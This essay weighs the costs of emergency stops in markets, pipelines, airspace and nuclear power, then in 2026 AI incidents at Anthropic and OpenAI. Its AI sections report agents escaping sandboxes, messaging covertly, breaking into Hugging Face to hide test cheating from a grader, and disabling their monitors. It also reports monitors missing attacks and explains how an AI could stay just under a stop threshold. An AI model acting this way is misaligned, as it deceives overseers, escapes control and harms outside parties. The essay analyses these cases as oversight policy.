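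On 7 March, LME managers had discussed a price cap or a suspension but decided to wait because the war seemed to explain the rise. The main cause turned out to be large private contracts outside the exchange, which they could not see. If they had suspended trading overnight, there would have been no trades to cancel, but they would have stopped a market that still looked orderly to them. The LME later limited daily price moves to 15%. According to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025), the exchange maintains that the FCA never found that price bands could have prevented the disorder.

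### From markets to AI systems

Trading is easier to postpone than many services. When an exchange stops for 15 minutes, most people who wanted to trade can do so afterwards, at a better or worse price. People can't always make up for late wages or missed doses of medicine. The 15-minute halts of March 2020 are therefore weak evidence of how much harm stopping the payments firm would do. The 1933 bank holiday is a closer match, since it stopped payments for a week. Americans got through it partly because shopkeepers gave credit and some towns printed their own substitute money. A week's stop would probably do more harm if a firm's customers had no such fallback.

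The difference between the Michigan bank holiday and the national one applies better to AI. A stop is more likely to end well if people use it to fix the cause of the problem, or at least to protect everyone from the consequences. Besides repairing its agents, the payments firm could arrange in advance for a bank to lend wages to any customer whose payroll is late. Employees would then lose less during a stop, and customers would have less reason to panic at a rumour of one.

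Without such a promise, the firm could suffer a magnet effect of its own. Suppose customers know that it pauses all payments when its monitor detects unusual activity, and one Friday morning they hear that the monitor has flagged a few transfers. Many of them submit their payrolls early to make sure they go through. The monitor detects the surge, and the firm pauses payments when it might otherwise have stayed open that day.

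A thief has the opposite incentive. If he knows that seven strange transfers will trigger a stop, he makes six. A capable AI system that learned the threshold could do the same, or could do as much as possible just before it expected to be stopped. The engineer could make the trigger less predictable by choosing it at random each day from between four and ten transfers. A thief who made six a day would then have a 3 in 7 chance of tripping the alarm on any one day, and about an 81% chance over three days. But there would be more false trips on days when the trigger was four. Honest users also can't plan for a rule they haven't seen, and the LME's regulator objected to the exchange's silence about its bands.

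Knight's loss shows the risk of monitoring only a program's outside effects. The AI equivalent of a price breaker might trip when customers complain or the bank notices a surge in payments, and by then the agents could have done most of the damage. A limit on how much each agent can send in an hour would take effect sooner and wouldn't require anyone to know what had gone wrong.

The nickel case also suggests that operators should find out who can switch a brake off at five in the morning, and whether anyone else would notice. The LME could at least return to the last good state, because its rules let it cancel trades and the records were all in one place. A firm can similarly restore an agent's files from a backup. But it usually can't recall money that has left the banking system or erase a copy of the agent on somebody else's server, so it is less able than the LME was to stop late and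 repair the damage afterwards.

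## What stopping pipelines, flights and reactors has cost

Stopping a pipeline, an airline network or a power station leaves people without fuel, transport or heat, and some may die, whereas a trading halt mostly changes who gains and who loses money. Critics have argued that three such shutdowns did more damage than the dangers that prompted them: the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the closure of European airspace in 2010, and the closure of Japanese and German reactors after 2011.

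### What Colonial Pipeline knew at five in the morning

Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, a Colonial Pipeline employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's business network. The control centre supervisor ordered a halt. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55, and by 6:10 they had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline, according to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), the chief executive's statement to Congress. The pipeline normally carried about 100 million gallons of gasoline, diesel and jet fuel a day, nearly half of what the American East Coast used.

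A criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted business systems and copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data. The supervisor did not know how the attackers had got in or how far they had gone. The company feared that the attackers' software would spread to the operational network, which controls the pipeline. In 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had warned pipeline operators about attackers who moved from a gas compression facility's corporate network into its operational network. That facility shut down for about two days.

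A month after the attack, Blount told senators that even a one percent chance that the operational network was compromised made it "worth shutting the pipeline system down" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). By then, investigators had found no sign that DarkSide had reached that network. He added that DarkSide does not usually attack such networks.

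iON United relayed a CNN report with a different explanation, that Colonial stopped the pipeline because the attack had compromised its billing system. If so, the company cut off the East Coast's fuel because it gave its own losses more weight than its customers'. The timing fits Blount's account better, since the supervisor gave the order shortly after learning of the note, before anyone could have known how the attack would affect billing. But business systems may help explain why the shutdown lasted so long. The Stack reported at the time that damage to the automated ticketing system used for billing could delay the restart, and Blount said Colonial had to restore critical business systems before it could run the whole pipeline again.

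### The ransom and the shortage

On the first evening, Colonial decided to negotiate, and the next day it paid 75 bitcoins, worth about $4.4 million. The Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of them. *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack* (Tucker and Fox, 2021) reported that this was most of the payment. The decryption tool Colonial received only partly worked, and the company was still restoring its finance systems a month later.

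The pipeline began returning to service on the evening of 12 May, after a shutdown of about five and a half days. By then drivers were hoarding fuel, sometimes in garbage bags, and fighting in queues. Senator Josh Hawley said nearly 16,000 filling stations had no fuel. Stations took time to refill after the pumps restarted, because fuel moves through the pipe at little more than walking pace.

The cost of the shortage is much harder to measure than the ransom. Most of the fuel arrived late rather than being lost, some stations had stocks, and Colonial ran a few local lines by hand. If each delayed gallon cost people $1 in queues, detours and missed work, 550 million gallons would have cost $550 million, or 125 times the ransom. At ten cents a gallon, the cost would still be more than 12 times the ransom.

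That comparison does not show that Colonial should have left the pipeline running. The company both stopped the pipeline and paid the ransom, and the stop was a precaution against much worse harm, such as an attacker raising the pressure until the pipe burst. The table uses the same $1 a gallon to estimate how much harm a stop had to prevent to justify its cost.

| Length of the stop | Cost | Harm it must prevent if the threat is 1% likely | Harm it must prevent if the threat is 10% likely |
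|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | $4 million | $420 million | $42 million |
| One day | $100 million | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Five and a half days | $550 million | $55 billion | $5.5 billion |

If an attack closed the whole pipeline for two months, the delays would cost about $6 billion at this rate. That makes Blount's one percent test reasonable for the first few hours, when most customers still had fuel in their tanks, but very hard to defend for the whole stop. The supervisor was almost certainly right to stop the pipeline at dawn. Whether the company should have kept it stopped until Wednesday depends on how quickly it could have checked the operational network and whether it could have run more of the pipeline in the meantime.

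### Would separate systems have allowed a narrower stop?

In an article published on the day of the restart, S&P Global (2021) asked security specialists this question. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy said that an operator with a clear view of its equipment can find the affected asset or section and shut down only that. Siemens Energy sells products for this, so he had a commercial interest in the answer. Barbara Rembiesa, who heads an association of IT asset managers, asked why Colonial would have stopped everything if it could see into each segment of its network.

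Nicholas Friedman, a risk consultant, defended Colonial by suggesting that it might have had excellent monitoring and concluded from it that the attack was serious enough for a full shutdown. Blount's later testimony makes this unlikely, since he said the company knew neither the origin nor the scope of the attack, and that it took days to see into the damaged systems.

Most companies already put a barrier between their business and operational networks, but Johan Vermij, an analyst at 451 Research, said that people too often breach it by connecting business software directly to operational equipment to make updates easier. A supervisor who can't rule this out has little reason to trust the barrier in an emergency. Separating the networks therefore limits how much has to be shut down only if somebody tests the barrier regularly and the control room can see the results.

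Colonial's other possible fallback was manual operation. During the stop, employees read pressure gauges and ran small portions of the line by hand. The company considered running the whole line this way but judged that repairing its computers would be faster. Many of the people who once ran pipelines without computers have retired, and Blount said Colonial was fortunate to still have the last of them.

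The federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, later alleged that Colonial had not tested a communication plan for manual operation at six locations between Louisiana and New Jersey, and that improvising had created extra risks. The law firm Vinson & Elkins criticised the case in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*. Testing a communication plan requires much less of a company than preparing to run 5,500 miles of pipe by hand, and it might not have shortened the stop much. But Colonial would at least have learned how much fuel it could deliver without its computers.

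### Six days without flights

Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano beneath an Icelandic glacier, erupted explosively on 14 April 2010, and the wind carried its ash over Europe. The authorities closed much of the continent's airspace for about six days. Airlines cancelled roughly 100,000 flights, and about 10 million passengers could not travel.

International guidance was for pilots to avoid volcanic ash altogether. It set no safe concentration because engine makers had never agreed on one. Forecasters used a computer model to predict where the ash would drift, and national authorities closed the airspace there, even where the predicted ash was very thin. Such a rule causes little disruption near a remote volcano, where aircraft can fly round the cloud, but over Europe they had no way round it.

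The rule had come from two frightening incidents. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet flew into ash over Indonesia and lost all four engines. In 1989 the same thing happened to a KLM jumbo over Alaska. Ash melts in the hot part of a jet engine and then hardens on the turbine, restricting the airflow. Both crews restarted their engines after falling thousands of metres, and nobody died. But both aircraft had met dense ash fairly close to a volcano, while pilots over Germany or France would have met a much thinner cloud that had travelled for days.

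Airlines objected loudly, and their trade body, IATA, estimated that they had lost $1.7 billion in revenue. That figure excludes stranded passengers' losses and the gains made by railways and hotels. The consultancy Oxford Economics, working for the aircraft maker Airbus, estimated that the world economy lost about $4.7 billion in the first week. Both estimates came from an industry that wanted airspace open, though neither is implausible for disruption on that scale.

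If an airliner with 150 people aboard crashes, and preventing each death is worth $10 million, the loss is about $1.6 billion including the aircraft. At the Oxford Economics figure, closing the airspace was worthwhile if it prevented about three such crashes. Three crashes in 100,000 flights would be around 50 times the rate at which airlines lost Western-built jets in 2010. That risk was credible for flights through dense ash, but much less credible for flights through the thin edges of the cloud.

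### Changing the threshold in the middle of the crisis

Several airlines, including KLM, Lufthansa and British Airways, flew test flights during the closure and reported no damage, but so few flights were weak evidence of safety. Forty safe flights can only rule out, with 95% confidence, a crash risk above 7% per flight. To show with the same confidence that the risk was below three in 100,000, airlines would have needed about 100,000 safe flights, as many as they had cancelled.

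Inspecting engines gives more information than counting crashes, because damage appears long before an engine fails. The Finnish Air Force inspected fighters that had flown on 15 April and found melted ash inside an engine. This supported the airspace closure, although fighter engines differ from airliner engines and nobody knew exactly how much ash the fighters had flown through.

On 20 April, after consulting engine makers, Britain's aviation regulator began allowing flights where the model predicted less than 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre. The previous limit was about 0.2 milligrams. An engine that draws in 1,000 cubic metres of air a second would take in about 7 kilograms of ash an hour at the new limit, compared with 0.7 at the old one, though most of it would bypass the hot core. In May the regulator also allowed flights of limited duration at up to 4 milligrams.

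Critics said the change proved that the original rule had been far too strict, since engines that could tolerate 2 milligrams on 20 April could also have done so on 15 April. Defenders replied that nobody could have relied on that figure on the 15th, because the manufacturers had not yet accepted it. Both are right, and the main failure came before the eruption, when manufacturers and regulators knew that ash could reach Europe but had little reason to pay for engine tests while the rule seemed to cost nothing. The new limit also relied on modelled ash concentrations that could be wrong by a wide margin.

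A year later, a laboratory study by Sigurdur Gislason, Susan Stipp and colleagues (2011) supported the defenders of the airspace closure. It compared dry ash collected in Iceland during the explosive phase with ash from a later, more typical phase. Meltwater from the glacier had shattered the hot magma into unusually fine grains, which could travel high and far. The grains were hard and sharp enough to sandblast windows, stayed sharp after two weeks of stirring in water, and could melt inside a jet engine. The ash was dangerous, and closing the airspace was a reasonable response.

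The study's findings contradict critics who dismissed the ash as harmless dust. They do not settle the dispute about thin ash, because the danger to an engine also depends on how much ash it takes in, and samples collected near the volcano cannot show how much was over Paris. The researchers also developed a protocol for assessing fresh ash within about a day. If the closure cost $800 million a day, using the protocol to reopen even part of the airspace two days sooner would have saved a great deal of money.

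### Japan after Fukushima

When the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, as designed. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor stops, so the reactor must still be cooled to reach a safe state. The tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

Japan then took its other reactors out of service, mostly as each came due for inspection, and by May 2012 none was running. Two ran for about a year from that summer, and the next restart was in August 2015. There were no agreed conditions for ending the shutdown, and the people who ordered the first closures probably did not expect most of the reactors to sit idle for years. *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*, from the industry news service World Nuclear News, reported one estimate of how many deaths the shutdown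 caused.

That estimate came from Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. Prices generally rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, so the researchers could compare how electricity use and deaths changed across regions. Where prices rose, people used less electricity, and more of them died during very cold weather. Neidell and colleagues attributed about 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. Those cities held 28% of the population, so a similar effect nationwide would mean about 4,500 deaths.

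They compared this with the deaths from the accident, including roughly 1,200 connected with the evacuation, and concluded that halting nuclear production had killed more people. The comparison does not show whether Japan should have closed the reactors, since closing them could not prevent an accident that had already happened. The answer depends on how likely a second accident was and how many people it might have killed. The journal version, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021), had a more cautious title, and its abstract no longer compared the two death tolls.

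A rough calculation shows how dangerous the reactors would have to be to justify closing them. If each death is valued at $10 million, 4,500 deaths amount to $45 billion. Japan's government has estimated the cost of compensation, clean-up and decommissioning at about ¥21.5 trillion, or roughly $190 billion. If a second accident would have cost the same, the closures were worthwhile only if they reduced the chance of one during those four years by at least 24 percentage points. With about 50 reactors, that is one accident per 850 reactor-years. By 2011, the world's reactors had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents of the highest severity, or one per 7,000 reactor-years.

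This leaves out the cost of imported fuel, which would strengthen the case against the closures. But the world average was probably too low for Japan in 2011, because engineers had just learned that they had underestimated tsunamis, and other coastal plants might have had the same weakness. That is a good reason to stop all the reactors while checking their defences, but a weaker one for keeping a well-protected reactor idle in its fourth winter.

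The estimate of 4,500 deaths is also rough, though the objections to it don't show that stopping the reactors was harmless. After the accident the government urged people to save electricity, so some may have turned off their heating for reasons other than price. Extending the result from large cities to the whole country assumes that people elsewhere heat their homes in the same way. Some of those who died in the cold were probably frail and might not have lived much longer, which matters if the loss is measured in years of life instead of deaths.

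### Germany's phase-out

Germany shut almost half of its reactors within days of the Fukushima accident, initially for three months. It then decided to keep them closed permanently and to close the rest by 2022. Germany had already planned a phase-out once before, in 2002. No German reactor had suffered an accident comparable to Fukushima, and a tsunami was not a realistic threat to any of them.

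Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of this came from deaths caused by air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) reports 1,100 such deaths a year, which implies a value of at least $7.6 million per death.

Nobody could count those deaths directly, because a death from air pollution looks like any other death from heart or lung disease. Jarvis and colleagues used hourly records of power stations and a machine-learning model to estimate how much each station would have generated if the closed reactors had kept running. They found that coal-fired stations and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and estimated how the extra pollution affected health.

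In the version published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues lowered their estimate of the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. The wide range shows how much the estimate depends on the method. They still concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

The argument therefore depends on the value of the accident risk. Suppose the phase-out closed ten reactors and an accident would cost €200 billion, slightly more than the Japanese estimate. A cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year would then be justified only if those reactors would otherwise have had an accident once every 250 to 670 reactor-years, more than ten times the historical rate. If an accident near a large German city would cost €2 trillion, the required rate falls to one in 2,500 to 6,700 reactor-years, not far from the historical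 rate. But the historical rate includes Chernobyl, a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building, so a supporter of the phase-out would have to assume a very high accident cost and also take a pessimistic view of German reactors' safety.

Some supporters would accept those assumptions because they favor precaution against catastrophes with no clear upper limit. Others might say the closures encouraged investment in wind and solar power, which would reduce pollution in later years. The comparison with reactors that kept running counts that benefit only if the model includes it. Judging by the evidence on accidents and pollution, though, the closures probably did more harm than they prevented, and Germany could have closed coal-fired stations first.

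### How to judge a stop afterwards

If an emergency brake works, the harm it was meant to prevent does not happen, so the best evidence that it was necessary never appears. When volcanic ash closed much of European airspace in 2010, the costs were on television every night. No airliner crashed in the ash, but that does not show that the closure saved lives, because there would also have been no crashes if the ash had been harmless.

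Unlike airspace closures, reactor closures can cause harm that is harder to see than the danger that prompted them. Many people saw the explosions at Fukushima, but the deaths from cold homes and coal smoke after reactors closed appeared only in statistical models. A reviewer who counts only visible harm will therefore criticise airspace closures too much and reactor closures too little.

It is fairer to judge the decision-makers by what they knew at the time. A company can be right to stop each time even if most of its stops turn out to be unnecessary, like the payments firm, which could break even with 19 false trips for every real threat. The lack of any trace of DarkSide in Colonial's operational network is therefore very little help in judging the supervisor's decision. It matters more for judging the following days, because each check that found nothing should have lowered the company's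 estimate of the threat and made it more willing to restart.

Decision-makers may later exaggerate their fears to defend themselves. An organisation can prevent this by having staff record, at the time of the stop, how likely they think the threat is and what evidence would change their minds. After several dozen stops, reviewers can check whether threats rated 10% likely were real about one time in ten, and whether staff are consistently too nervous or too calm.

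Near misses provide evidence when disasters are too rare to count. Nobody died on the two jumbo jets whose engines failed in ash, but airlines learned more about ash from those flights than from decades of uneventful ones. At Colonial, the equivalent would be a failed attempt by the attackers to enter the operational network. Reviewers have to search deliberately for near misses and also count the times a similar threat came to nothing, or they will remember only the frightening cases.

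Partial comparisons can help when a stop affected some people more than others. Neidell and colleagues compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. In May 2011 another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted more powerfully than Eyjafjallajökull, but under new, higher ash limits airlines cancelled only about 900 flights, and no planes crashed. This is some evidence for the new limits, though Grímsvötn's ash was coarser and fell sooner, and the winds were different.

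Investigators can also test the danger after the emergency is over, as Gislason and colleagues did with the ash. Engineers could feed measured amounts of ash into an old engine and then inspect it, which would do more to settle the dispute over thin ash than arguing about what happened in 2010.

The payments firm can test whether its stop was necessary more reliably than anyone could for Europe's airspace. If the engineer saved the agents' working memory and records before she stopped them, her team can run copies on an isolated system with imitation bank accounts and see what they would have done next. If the copies keep sending money to the strange accounts in 40 out of 50 runs, the stop probably prevented real harm. If they never do, it may have been a false trip. The result is less reliable if the agents can tell that the bank is an imitation, or if a thief was sending them new instructions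 that the team cannot reproduce. The firm loses the chance to run this test if somebody responds to the emergency by immediately wiping the servers.

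## Two AI stops in 2026: Anthropic's models withdrawn and OpenAI's training pause

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies stopped some of their most capable models. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from its customers because of a government order. In July, OpenAI paused part of its training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Both companies published dates and reasons, so anyone willing to guess some of the costs can apply the break-even rule to their decisions.

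### Why a ban on foreign users stopped everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The Associated Press article *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes Fable as a limited version of Mythos, which Anthropic let few people use because of fears about cyberattacks.

On Friday afternoon, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreign person use either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

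The same day, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers, including Americans. It said it could not technically block only foreigners at such short notice. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but the order was based on nationality, so it barred a French engineer in Boston from using Fable but not an American in Paris. A company's account may also serve hundreds of employees whose nationality Anthropic has never checked.

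Anthropic also had more to lose from stopping too little than from stopping too much. If it let a foreigner in by mistake, it would violate the order, whereas customers would bear much of the harm from blocking Americans needlessly. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, reports that the company blocked everyone to make sure it complied. Before ordering a partial stop, a government should therefore ask whether the operator has the technical means to carry it out.

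### The dispute over the reasons

The government was worried about misuse, and neither model had escaped or defied its operators. The withdrawal is therefore evidence about how broad a stop should be, but it does not show whether one can contain a rogue system.

Commerce did not publish its letter. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could get round the safeguards and use the models' full abilities to find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The letter relied on two legal powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and the other over exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

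Anthropic said its own tests had found only a few minor bugs, all already known. It disagreed that this was "cause for recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and warned that the same standard would halt almost every new release by the leading developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It also complained that the letter did not specify the danger.

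Outside lawyers mostly questioned the order's breadth. Mayer Brown thought the risk from foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But it found no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person in every country. Commerce had also issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 under which using software over the internet did not count as exporting it.

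Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggested that Commerce publicly explain what the threat was, what would remove it, and whether other companies' models might have the same weakness. This would have helped with the legal argument and also with the restart, because Anthropic could hardly prove it had fixed the problem without a description of it.

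### How access returned

On 26 June, two weeks after the withdrawal, a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter also exempted foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. It did not exempt Fable 5, the model for the general public, which still needed a licence at the end of June.

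It made sense to let these organisations back first, but the original stop had left the people defending critical infrastructure without a strong security tool for two weeks, even though the government's concern was cyberattacks. In the break-even formula, this reduces e, the share of the harm that a stop prevents.

A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, so at least one customer considered its loss serious enough to go to court. Mayer Brown, Just Security and Associated Press give no figure for customers' losses. The losses were probably smaller than if the models had been withdrawn a year later, because customers had had access for only three days and could presumably return to older models.

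Delaying a launch is less disruptive than a recall because nobody has built anything on the model yet. On the day of the second letter, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models to a small group of partners first.

### What the withdrawal had to prevent

Suppose 200 million people each lost an average of ten cents a day by using an older model. The withdrawal would then have cost $20 million a day, or $280 million over two weeks. Suppose also that, if the officials' fears were justified, attackers would have done $10 billion of harm in that time, and that the withdrawal would have prevented only half of it because some attackers would have switched to other models. The break-even probability that the fears were justified is then $280 million / $5 billion, or 5.6%.

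Anthropic could instead have blocked every request about computer security while it repaired the safeguards. Suppose this narrow block would have cost a tenth as much, $28 million, and prevented $3 billion of harm. The table gives the break-even probability for each choice, first with these figures and then with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumptions | Narrow block instead of nothing | Withdrawal instead of nothing | Withdrawal instead of narrow block |
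|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.9% | 5.6% | 12.6% |
| Attackers often get round the narrow block, so it prevents only $1 billion | 2.8% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| Each user loses one cent a day | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Other models are nearly as useful to attackers, so both measures prevent a tenth as much | 9.3% | 56% | Never |

The narrow block is justified at a lower probability than the withdrawal in every row. This holds as long as the block costs a tenth as much as the withdrawal and prevents more than a tenth as much harm. It fails if the researchers' method would have defeated any filter Anthropic could have added, which is possible, since the complaint was that people could get around the existing ones.

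Whether the withdrawal itself was worthwhile is much less certain and depends mainly on what attackers could already do with other models. Anthropic said that other companies' models had the same weaknesses. If so, the last row is the most realistic and the withdrawal was probably a mistake. If Fable and Mythos gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, a fairly small probability was enough to justify it. The government may have had evidence of this, but it did not publish any with the order.

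If a quarter of the users were Americans, blocking them as well as foreigners cost them $70 million over the two weeks. A nationality check could have prevented most of that loss, but a foreign intelligence service could have evaded it by borrowing or stealing an American's account. The total withdrawal was therefore more expensive than the order required, but probably more effective.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

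In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments. Many of the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but some found ways to reach the internet and communicate with each other. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
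| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The work continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test | The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | A shared software service failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
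| 7 July | They had blocked the routes they knew about | They resumed the tests |
| 19 July | An alarm showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | They began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face | They blocked the test completely and told Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | One more version of the model was still running after the main shutdown | They shut it down on 29 July |

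Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, within a day of the restart, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Stopping a single agent would have achieved little. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a separate investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. Of those agents, 700 joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to cheat on the test, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to hide the cheating from the program that graded the test.

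On 27 June the alarm sounded and the responders found the right cause, but the on-call staff still judged that they could let the test run, so a more sensitive alarm would not have helped. In July, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen it in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

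OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the earlier monitors did not cover these tests. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting such behaviour, so this breach would be easier to detect than a new kind of attack. An alert also helps only if somebody then stops the agents.

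OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their independent investigation didn't cover the decisions in May and June and can't settle whether staff should have acted sooner. Forlini adds that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, which makes it harder to tell how much those instructions contributed.

### What the response cost

After finding the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for the company's latest models intended for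 release.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company restarted it on 28 August under new security requirements, while still holding back some smaller experiments.

The breach was only one reason for the pause. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI defines these as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Attributing the whole cost of the pause to the breach would therefore be wrong.

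Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting staff time, delayed products or Hugging Face's own losses. OpenAI said only that the security work had brought "great cost" and delays.

The new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, and this cost continues after the pause. If OpenAI monitored $5 million of computing a day, the extra $1 million a day would add up to more than the highest estimate for the investigation after 15 days, and to $365 million after a year. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI is absorbing this cost instead of charging its customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the pause would affect later releases but that new models would still arrive soon.

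OpenAI's customers lost much less on the day training paused than Anthropic's did on the day its models were withdrawn. A training run is fairly safe to stop, because engineers can save the model and continue later, and few people outside the company rely on it from hour to hour. Recalling a released model interrupts everyone who is using it. A company that discovers a danger during training can therefore usually justify stopping on weaker evidence than one that discovers it after release.

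Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that a pause should last until a company can meet a safety standard, rather than for a fixed time. Her view is consistent with the break-even rule, since a pause that reduces no risk only adds cost. OpenAI partly followed this approach by keeping its largest training run on hold after the two weeks ended.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Its published tests give some reason to doubt this. Axios reports that Anthropic described running 40 simulated attacks past its monitors, ten times each, in a risk report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Safeguards that make misbehaviour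 less likely could still work well, but these results give little reason to rely on monitors to catch it.

### Pause unless the alarm is false

OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies to the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

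On 27 June, the staff asked whether the problem was serious enough to require a stop. Under the new rule, if the alert had counted as severe, they would have had to show there was no problem. They couldn't have done so, because they had already traced the alert to agents misusing OpenAI's systems, so the test would have stopped two weeks before the breach.

The break-even rule can justify such a demanding standard when a pause is cheap. Suppose pausing one run for a day costs $200,000 and would prevent $50 million of harm if the threat is real. The break-even probability is 0.4%, so staff should let the run continue only if they are at least 99.6% sure the alarm is false. If the pause cost $5 million, 90% would be enough. The same standard would be much too strict for a business like the payments firm if every pause lasted a weekend. Since most alarms may be false, the standard will also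 stop a good deal of harmless work.

The rule still depends on people responding to alerts. OpenAI says it is building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds within a short time, and that it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. For Astra's customers, monitors already stop activity that may be unauthorised, and OpenAI warns that they will sometimes stop legitimate work. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when another company's software uses Astra directly, the task stops.

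### The rule in September

On 20 September, an agent in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot outside OpenAI. 吴 (2026) reports in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that people began reviewing it three minutes later. But the training run ended only after two and a half hours.

If this was one of the most severe alerts, the rule called for a pause about 45 minutes after the agent got out, an hour and three-quarters earlier than the actual pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed, which may explain the delay. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the one in July, so the delay may have done little harm. The same delay would matter far more in a fast-growing emergency, since harm that doubles every 15 minutes would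 double seven times and become 128 times as large.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months. 金融界's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese report on a later OpenAI disclosure, says the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, after the company investigated and strengthened its defences. One agent caused the alarm, but others in similar sandboxes might have found the same gap, which is a reasonable argument for the wider stop.

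The September incident is encouraging about detection. In July, agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before the alarm that led OpenAI to stop them, compared with 15 minutes in September. It is less encouraging about the switch itself, and about containment, since an agent got out again after the summer's security work. A single incident also can't show how often the monitors miss something. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases in October in which agents switched off or weakened their monitors.

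### Were OpenAI's stops worth their cost?

OpenAI had chances to stop before the breach that would have cost much less than its pause afterwards. The table applies the break-even rule to three of its decisions. All the dollar figures are assumptions. The $50 million covers investigation and repairs at both companies. The $7 billion is the harm that a pause might prevent if a more capable model attacked something like a hospital network or a bank. The pause costs $25 million a day in delayed work.

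| Decision | Cost of stopping | Preventable harm if the threat is real | Break-even probability | If the harm is a fifth as large | If the harm is five times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: stop the test for two weeks | $5 million | $50 million | 10% | 50% | 2% |
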